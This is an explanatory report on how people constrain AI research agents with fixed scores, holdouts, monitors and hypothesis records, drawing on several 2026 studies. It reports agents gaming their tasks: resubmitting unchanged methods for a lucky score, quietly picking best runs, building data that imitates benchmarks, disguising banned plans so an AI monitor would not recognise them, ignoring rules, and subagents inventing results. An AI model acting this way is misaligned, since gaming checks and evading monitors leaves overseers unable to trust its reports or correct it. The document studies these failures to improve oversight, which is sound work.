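A person can keep some control over an agent without locking a full plan, by fixing only the data, the score and the budget and letting the agent change anything else. The agent does not have to state a hypothesis or commit to an analysis. It tries as many versions as the budget allows and keeps the best one. This suits work that aims for a better product, such as a faster training method, but the lock defines only what counts as better.

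### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, released the best-known example in 2026, a small program called autoresearch. Three files matter:

- One holds the data preparation and the scoring code, which the agent may not touch.
- One holds a small language model and the code that trains it. The agent may rewrite any of this.
- One holds the instructions, which the person writes and revises.

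The agent edits the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and reads the score. If the score improves, the agent saves the change and builds on it. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text outside its training data, so lower is better. The measure does not depend on the model's vocabulary size, so the agent can redesign the model and still compare it fairly with earlier versions. In an announcement quoted by Garry's List in *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, Karpathy also suggested using the loop to compare different prompts and agents.

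An agent limited to five minutes a run can make nearly 100 attempts in eight hours. The time limit is also part of the measure, since a change that helps only in longer training will look like a failure.

### Four parts for economists

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, turned the loop into a research protocol with four parts:

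| Part | What it does | In Shin's study |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction contract | States the goal, the rules and the budget in plain language | Find a rule for tuning a forecasting method, in about 200 experiments |
| Immutable evaluator | Runs every candidate on the same data and returns one score | Forecast error for 2000 to 2016 |
| Editable script | Holds the only code the agent may change | The code that combines the forecasts |
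| Experiment log | Lists every attempt, its score and whether the agent kept it | One row per experiment |

When the search is over, the researcher scores the final script once on holdout data that the agent never had.

Shin tested the protocol on forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Economists often combine the predictions of several forecasters, 23 in this case, and a simple average is known to be hard to beat. Shin and Francis Diebold had earlier devised a method that drops some forecasters and moves the weights of the rest closer to equal. They had chosen its two settings with hindsight. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, had to find a rule that sets them from past data alone. Looking ahead was forbidden, and the evaluator prevented it by passing only past data to the script.

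Three separate searches ran 661 experiments. The table gives each method's forecast error relative to the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Search data, 2000–2016 | Holdout, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, settings chosen with hindsight | 0.930 | 0.995 |
| Run 1 (232 experiments) | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 (228 experiments) | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 (201 experiments) | 0.808 | 1.089 |

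Run 2 cut the error by 49% on the search data and by 19% on the holdout. Run 3 had a 19% gain on the search data but a loss on the holdout. The holdout covers only 36 quarters, and none of the three results differs significantly from the simple average, so even the two successes could be luck.

The log also showed how far the agents strayed from the question. Their contract included the instruction "Do not try to combine with other methods", but also a suggestion to try "more radical approaches" if they ran out of ideas. Run 2 abandoned the original method and ranked the forecasters by recent accuracy, then corrected each forecast for the latest error. The correction produced most of the run's gain, and the holdout figure without it was 0.990. The simpler variants that stayed closest to the assigned method did no better than the simple average on the holdout. Shin therefore got better forecasts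 from two of the runs, but not the tuning rule he had asked for.

Code can enforce a rule about which file the agent edits, because changes to other files are easy to detect. A rule about which ideas the agent may use is harder to enforce, and here the agent could raise its score by breaking it. The agent also wrote the log itself, but it saved each version of the script, so a researcher can recompute the scores.

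### The best of a hundred equal candidates

An agent that searches against a fixed score can still pick a version that scored well by luck. Suppose it tries 100 versions that are all exactly as good as the starting one, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest-scoring version will look about 1.25 points better than it is.

If the errors follow a normal curve, each score has a 99.3% chance of being less than 2.46 standard deviations above the truth. The chance that all 100 scores are below that level is 0.993^100, or about 50%, so the top score exceeds it about half the time. On average, the top score is 2.51 standard deviations too high, which is about 1.25 when the standard deviation is 0.5.

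| Equal versions tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | With an error of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 points |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 points |

The false lead from picking the best-scoring version grows more slowly with each attempt, and the first ten attempts add more to it than the next 90. This assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. If the agent scores every version on the same questions, the versions share some of the error and the false lead is smaller.

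In practice, some versions really are better. If the versions' true quality and the error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and σ, then a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average version is real. When τ and σ are equal, half the lead is real. As an agent runs out of good ideas, the true differences between versions shrink and the winner's lead becomes mostly luck.

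Keeping the best score also makes an agent reject real improvements. If the current record is 1.25 points too high, a new version that is truly one point better than the starting version has only a 31% chance of beating it. CONFIRM would at least raise the threshold for accepting a new version with every test, but the basic loop has no such correction.

Agents' logs suggest that both errors are common. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results the agents took to be improvements actually beat the run's best so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. On a hardware-design task, the figures were 29% and 52%. In that task, 20% of the results the agents dismissed were real improvements, so their verdicts were a very weak guide to which results were real improvements.

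An agent can improve its score by luck, without trying different ideas, if it trains the same thing repeatedly. Agents did this in InnovationEval, a test of agents on AI research that Owen published for the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2026. According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the agents ran many nearly identical trainings and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the task did not permit.

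Picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates the score more than picking one run for all of them. With ten identical runs and five datasets, an agent that picks the single run with the best average gains about 0.7 standard deviations of one dataset's error, while one that picks the best run on each dataset gains 1.54. The second gain is larger because the lucky errors all raise the score, so averaging cannot cancel them.

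Many similar runs also make it easier to report the wrong number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers that agents wrote for a different benchmark. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from another experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the number accepted 87% to 95% of these errors.

### Using holdout data once or many times

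Shin's protocol guards against lucky results with a single-use holdout. However greedy the search, scoring one final script on the holdout gives an unbiased estimate with an ordinary margin of error, because the holdout played no part in choosing that script. This is true only for the first use. If the researcher sees a poor result, sends the agent back to work and tests again on the same data, the holdout has become part of the search. Choosing the best of several final scripts by their holdout scores has the same effect on a smaller scale.

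Even a holdout used only once has limits. Shin assembled the file only after the searches had ended, so no agent could have opened it, but the model may have learned about the holdout years in training.

A holdout also measures performance only on data like its own. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) followed coding agents as they improved a prediction program whose evaluation data came from 2006. On a separate holdout from 2006, the 446 runs that obeyed the rules gained an average of 0.0280 over the starting program's score of 0.7148. On data from 2007 they gained 0.0092, about a third as much, and 33 runs did worse than the starting program, though none had on the 2006 holdout. Taking the best of three attempts added 0.0081 for 2006 and only 0.0022 for 2007.

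In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues devised a holdout that an analyst can use repeatedly. Only a separate program can read it. In the sycophancy study, it would work like this:

1. The agent submits a version of the fine-tuning method, with the fall in sycophancy it measured on its own questions, say 12 points.
2. The program measures the fall on the holdout questions.
3. If the two figures roughly agree, say 12 and 11, the program returns the agent's own figure. The agent learns only that it has not badly overfitted, which means tuning to quirks of its own questions.
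4. If they differ by more than a set margin, say 12 and 4, the program returns the holdout figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one person. Here it keeps each answer from depending much on any single question in the holdout, so the agent has little to tune to. With high probability, all the answers are close to the truth, even if the agent chooses each version after seeing the earlier answers. The number of versions the agent may check can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of mismatches allowed grows only with roughly the square of the size.

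A single-use holdout gives one unbiased estimate. A reusable holdout gives many approximate answers but needs more data. Autoresearch uses neither by default, because the agent sees the exact score of every attempt on the same validation text. Neither kind of holdout can show that the score measures the right thing.

### When the average improves and a region gets worse

A candidate can beat the others on the overall score and still fail on part of the problem. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, asked agents to improve the part of a global vegetation model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. The obvious repair is to lower its predictions generally, but that can damage them for places that do burn, such as the boreal forests of the far north. In one run, the agent produced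 two serious candidates:

| Candidate | Global score | Change in the boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The global scores differ by 0.0007, which is within the noise, while the boreal scores differ by more than 100 times as much. An agent that chose by the global score alone would have kept the candidate that broke the boreal forecasts.

Srinivasan and Paragiri's remedy is a separate monitor program. When the agent finishes a candidate, the monitor has a language model review the effects region by region, and can overrule the agent's choice or make the agent keep searching. In this run it rejected the aggressive candidate and accepted the gentler one. The agents' prompt already required regional checks, but an agent working without the monitor still damaged the boreal regions.

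The evidence is mainly this one run, as Srinivasan and Paragiri acknowledge, and the reviewer and the agent were both GPT-5.5. Deciding after the results are in also lets a reviewer biased against a candidate find a reason to reject it, because with enough regions almost any winner will be worse somewhere. A person could avoid this by writing a limit into the evaluator, for instance that no region may lose more than 0.02, but they would have to know in advance which regions matter and how much loss is tolerable.

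### Predictions stored beside results

Shin's log records what the agent tried and how each attempt scored, but not what the agent expected. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a loop, built on autoresearch, in which an agent studies how simulated four-legged robots learn to navigate in unfamiliar settings. The loop adds an immutable card for each experiment that stores the agent's prediction beside the outcome, in a fixed format, so the agent cannot quietly revise a hypothesis that failed. Over several batches of experiments, the agent disproved one of its own hypotheses, found a bottleneck that people had overlooked and revived an approach they had dropped.

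In the sycophancy study, a card might contain the prediction "adding examples of polite disagreement will cut reversals by three points", with the measured fall of 0.4 points beside it. One card is weak evidence, but after 100 cards a person could count how often the agent's reasons led to correct predictions. If the agent improves the score but its predictions are no better than guesses, the improvement is probably due to luck.

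The robot project also leaves every subjective judgement to a component that stores the user's research preferences, while subordinate agents do only mechanical work. The user's preferences therefore guide those judgements only as accurately as the component records them.

### Automated alignment researchers at Anthropic

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied a stricter version of the fixed-score design to AI safety. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten faults out of small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel and shared their results.

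| People decided | The agents decided |
|---|---|
| The ten faults and the model to repair for each | Which training method to try |
| The benchmarks and the formula for the score | What training data to build |
| About 30 minutes of training per attempt, and 48 hours in all | Which earlier results to build on |
| Bans on using benchmark data and on copying a stronger model's answers | When to switch approach |

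Software enforced much of this. Before each run, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method, without results, and the system froze it. One AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, and another checked that it matched the paper. The evaluator scored only code that had passed, and any edited code needed approval again. The frozen paper resembles an experiment card, but it fixes a description of the method rather than a predicted result.

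For each fault, the agents worked to improve three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half its gap to 100%, a share of 0.5. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which multiplies the *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. Three shares of 0.5 give 0.5, while shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 give zero, although both sets have an ordinary average of 0.5. This prevents the kind of trade that Srinivasan and Paragiri saw, at least between benchmarks. A method also had to pass a check on general knowledge, maths and following instructions.

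Each fault also had a second benchmark, hidden from the agents by blocking access at the operating-system level. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to put through two further tests, so, as they point out, it served as a validation set for those tests. The independent test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the target, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

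### Against 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours, and the ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

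The agents mostly worked by seeing a score and trying again, which the people could not do. The geometric mean made this worse, because an idea scored zero if it failed to improve just one of the benchmarks. An agent that got a zero could see which benchmark had failed and fix the method. A human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check on only four of the seven faults.

Luck also favoured the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, against about four human ideas per fault. If every method were equally good and the errors were independent, the best of 150 would look about 2.6 standard deviations too good, and the best of four about one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods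 and people refine them.

A monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods after the runs and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a banned plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. The only cheating to reach the top three of a leaderboard was a lucky resubmission, and no cheating attempt became a reported result. The rule against resubmission removes only the most obvious form of the problem, because an agent that submits 150 slightly different methods has almost as many chances of a lucky score as one that submits the same method 150 times.

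### How much the measure decided

The agents were largely free to choose their methods, but for each fault they mostly settled on one. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that began from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well.

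When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over to other tests. In this setup, the person who picked the benchmarks seems to have influenced the result more than the person who suggested a method.

The capability check is another example. It rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points to fail. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With four times as many questions, the intervals would have been half as wide, and a drop of about six points would have been enough to fail. If those five drops are real, whether those methods passed depended on the size of the test set.

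The researchers' definitions also limit what the results mean. They defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. The agents' sycophancy benchmarks included part of ELEPHANT, on which Gemini ranked very differently than on SycEval. The hidden benchmark and the Petri scenarios were designed to target the same mechanism as the agents' benchmarks. Success on them shows that a repair carries over to new situations, but not that it covers what other experts would call sycophancy.

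In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and Petri itself supplied the score. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, the best version reached 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri could no longer serve as an independent test because the agent had optimised against it.

Chen and colleagues chose faults with established benchmarks partly because these make errors easier to catch. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research lacks checks like these. Many tasks are too vague to score and too hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive. A fixed score avoids this during the search, but choosing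 the score raises the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each benchmark to check that it measured the intended behaviour. That is feasible for a known fault, such as giving in to a user's mistake. If a fault is new or very rare, there may be no benchmark to check, and somebody has to notice the fault before an agent can work on it.

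## Two open-ended research projects given to agents

Many research questions come without a benchmark. The researcher has to work out what would count as an answer, often by trying several things first, so it is hard to say at the start what a plan should lock. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two such questions. Each was the central question of a paper submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answer. Those papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

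Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that lets a model work on a computer for days. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, rented graphics processors and access to the open web. People intervened three times: to fix a software fault, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for more readable drafts.

### Personas and silent failures

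Language models have fairly stable patterns of behaviour, or personas. The first agent had to find out whether a persona can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits act independently, and a test on at least one behaviour it had not trained directly. The usual alternative is activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The agent's brief described this approach as flawed.

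The second question concerned prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN, which read a set of labelled examples from a table and predict the remaining cases in one pass, without further training. Their accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data differ and accuracy holds up. It could choose any method that exploited something particular to these networks, so that the same idea would work worse, or not at all, on an ordinary model.

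These briefs fixed the question and left the hypotheses, data, metrics, baselines and decision rule to the agent. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 (reject) and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits, such as cheerful and cautious. Its main measure was the share of a reply's words that appeared on a list for each trait. That is close to circular if the agent has just trained the model on text full of those words.

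Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the network, found that none worked, and concluded that none could. The agent then recommended an alarm that uses only a model's outputs and would work on any model, although the brief had asked for the opposite.

The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and are co-authors of the evaluation. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who conceived the project, acknowledge that they are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and that this could have influenced the study. Because there were only two papers and the reviewers could have been biased, the scores are a rough guide. The specific criticisms are more persuasive because the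 AI reviewers that the agents consulted made many of the same ones.

### Ideas dropped after small tests

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then gave up on most of these hypotheses very quickly.

The personas agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It ran a quick test of one, got some positive results, and settled on it after five hours without trying the other two. It had hoped to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviours, but dropped that claim after an early test found nothing. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It tested on real tables but created the data shifts artificially. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction afterwards, and both finished with more than half of their model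 credit unspent.

A small test that finds no effect is a poor reason to drop an idea. Suppose an agent pilots the new method in the sycophancy study on 50 questions, and the new model and the comparison model each give way on 20 of them. The estimated fall in sycophancy is zero, but the 95% interval extends about 19 points either way, so the true fall could easily be ten points. To narrow the interval to five points either way, the agent would need about 740 questions (treating the two models' answers as independent). Under the study's decision rule, the pilot result counts as "no answer", not "failure".

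Most of the safeguards in the earlier cases protect against false positives. These agents were more likely to produce false negatives, and a multiplicity correction would have made that worse. A plan can guard against false negatives by stating how large a test must be before an agent may abandon an idea.

### Rules without a lock

Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents explore too little in trial runs, so they added rules to the instructions. The table shows some of these rules and the spending limit.

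| Rule | What enforced it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Explore for 48 hours before writing the paper | A gate that a subagent could open early | The personas agent settled on a method after five hours; the TabPFN agent committed to its main finding 40 hours early |
| Send the draft to refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool available | The instruction only | One of the two agents did |
| Keep the paper within nine pages | The instruction only | Both papers ran onto a tenth |
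| Spend at most $3,000 on the model | A fixed amount of credit | Neither agent reached the limit |

The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early on and then ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to how agents handle long projects. A model can hold only a limited amount of text, so the software periodically condenses the earlier part, and instructions can then have less effect. The software fault also forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the personas agent five times, and the agents lost some of what they had accumulated each time. The researchers doubt that the restarts mattered much, because both runs failed in the same ways.

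An instruction in a prompt works only while the agent remembers it and chooses to follow it, so it is not a lock. A script that rejects papers longer than nine pages works regardless. The exploration gate was closer to a lock, but a subagent (a helper the main agent can call) could override it by rating the exploration as sufficient. The gate also restricted only when the agent could start writing, so the agent could settle on its conclusions earlier.

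A script can easily count hours, but an agent can fill them with waiting or more small tests. It would be more useful to specify in advance what the exploration must include. For example, the personas agent could have been required to test each of its three methods on data it had not written itself.

The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' setup after the trial runs. It made broad changes based on evidence from a single run, and none of them seemed to fix the basic problems.

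### Claims the agents gave up

Before the runs, the researchers surveyed colleagues, and seven of 11 expected an agent to p-hack or cherry-pick its results. A review of the logs and code found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. The agents began with claims that would have been easier to publish and replaced them with negative results. When a replication of the TabPFN study seemed to reverse its negative finding, which would have made a more exciting paper, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

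This is quite different from Claude Code's behaviour in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers asked for supporting results. Nobody asked the shadow agents for a particular result, although their goal of writing a publishable paper gave them some reason to make their findings look better than they were.

Some of the collaborators thought settling early on a negative result was similar to gaming the task. A null result is easy to get from a weak experiment, and a paper full of caveats looks honest. Kirgis and colleagues did not count this as gaming, because it did not win the agents a good score. They also point out that the agents had to produce a paper and could not abstain. A plan that allowed "no answer" would have given the TabPFN agent an alternative to claiming that no such detector could exist.

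### Locking early or after a pilot

The runs give good reasons not to lock a project like this on the first day. The personas agent would probably have locked its hand-picked traits and word lists, then spent the week running the same weak design on a larger scale. Even without a lock, it did something similar when it repeated its negative finding on models from 3 to 14 billion parameters.

One of the agent's most useful experiments came after an AI reviewer rejected a draft. The agent compared its method with a rival steering method that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. A plan locked on the first day might not have included that comparison.

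There is also a good case for locking the plan after a pilot stage. When a review went badly, the agents usually narrowed a claim or added a caveat instead of redesigning the experiment. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. Across about 15 rounds, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance, and it raised several of the flaws that human experts later found most serious, including the hand-picked traits. If a reviewer had pointed out the hand-picked traits before the main experiments, the agent could have fixed the problem by editing the plan instead of having to start again.

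A pilot followed by a lock could work like this:

1. The agent lists its ideas and tests each one on realistic data. It may drop an idea only if the test was large enough to detect an effect worth having.
2. The pilot ends when it has used a fixed share of the budget, say a third.
3. A person reads the plan for the best idea, including its data, metric, baseline and decision rule.
4. Software locks the plan, and the agent runs it on data that the pilot did not use.
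5. If the result is negative, the agent reports it and may start another pilot with the remaining budget.

Adaptive trials follow the same principle, since they allow changes only under rules written in advance.

The cap in step 2 matters as much as the minimum in step 1. To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent most of its credit trying out hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It used up all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours still available. It had registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative result, but its experiments were still too small because nothing required the registered test to be large enough.

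Whether a pilot stage would help also depends on why the agents failed, which the study's co-authors disagree about. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they got stuck on an early view. Having to test several ideas before choosing might help an agent that gets stuck, but an agent that cannot think of a better design would finish the pilot with a weak plan, and the person reading it would have to improve it. Kirgis and colleagues tested neither an early lock nor a later one, so both arguments are still conjecture.

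### 936 studies led by agents

People decided even less in a much larger project run in autumn 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. Times Higher Education reports that people chose broad research themes, while 936 agents chose the specific hypotheses, designs and analyses. Over 12 weeks the agents published 936 studies, in areas such as the further training of language models and the inner workings of neural networks.

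The organisers compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints. Two AI judges scored the papers without knowing who had written each one. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores.

| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
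| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The gap in novelty is much larger by another measure. According to Times Higher Education, 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, the agents kept to small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Locking the specification would not have changed this, because preregistering a question does not make it more original. The agents' papers might have been more original if a person had chosen the hypothesis as well as the theme.

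A well-written paper can score highly for rigour even if its code is wrong. The organisers found that when evaluation relied only on a paper's text, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the experimental code. The AI judges also seem to have relied on text, since Times Higher Education describes at least their ratings of novelty and significance as text-based.

One laboratory set up a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers read each paper and also ran its code on the original data, which caught flaws that a text-only review had missed. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, states that checking important review comments by running the code reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The report is unclear about whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers'. If they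 were the papers', about half of the papers in question had a wrong main result, and if they were the reviewers', about half of the criticisms were mistaken. In both cases, reading the paper and its review would not have been enough to tell which was right.

Locking the code would not have caught these errors, as SlowLab's mistake showed. To catch them, a plan could require a separate agent or person to rerun the analysis before anyone accepts the conclusion.

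The agents did correct themselves in public. Times Higher Education reports that in their discussion groups they commonly withdrew mistaken claims before publication and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. This is consistent with the honest reporting in the two shadow projects.

The organisers' report had not been peer reviewed, and the project covered only computational research. Soha adds that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and that nobody had fully verified this. People may therefore have made some of the decisions credited to agents.

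### Recording every change of hypothesis

Exploring agents change their minds often, and it can be hard to see when or why. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, cite an analysis of agents' logs in which the agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of runs. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol is software that lets an agent revise its hypotheses freely but records each revision:

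1. The agent registers a hypothesis, a prediction that would test it, and a belief, which is its estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true.
2. After a test, it attaches the result as evidence and states a new belief with a reason. For calculations and analyses, the belief changes only if the agent certifies that the method was sound.
3. It can mark the hypothesis as supported only if the belief is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. If it cannot test the hypothesis further, it marks it as dormant and explains why.
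4. It can refine a hypothesis or merge several into a new one, as long as the earlier ones have been tested. These stay in the record.

Hashes link each entry to the one before it, so nobody can overwrite an entry unnoticed. Unlike in CONFIRM, the agent can revise any number of times without a statistical penalty.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three materials-science questions about which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favors, and why. In one run, GPT-5.5 proposed that an electronic effect explained the pattern. Its belief in this explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14 after testing. It then tried a refined version, and its belief in that fell from 0.58 to 0.18. An ordinary paper might include only the explanation that finally worked, but the record includes both failed attempts.

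The thresholds are weaker than they look, because the beliefs are the agent's own opinions. Under Bayes' rule, moving from 0.35 to 0.8 raises the odds from 0.54 to 4, which requires evidence about 7.4 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The protocol does not check that the evidence was this strong, so an agent could make that jump after a test that barely favoured the hypothesis. Someone reading the record could still do the calculation and object. POPPER computes its evidence from p-values, which leaves less room for opinion.

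Hypotheses formed by merging started with an average belief of 0.81, already above the threshold for support. Some confidence was reasonable, since the agent had tested the hypotheses that were merged. But in all three projects, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high starting beliefs only to good ideas, or may not have tested those ideas severely enough.

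The record also depends on the agent's cooperation. In one run with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached any results to the hypotheses.

In the personas project, the protocol would have listed the two untested methods as "proposed", and a person reading the record on the second day could have asked why the agent had not tried them. The protocol would not have stopped the TabPFN agent from rejecting six approaches on weak tests, because that agent could have certified the tests itself. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that a program or an independent agent should check the evidence instead.
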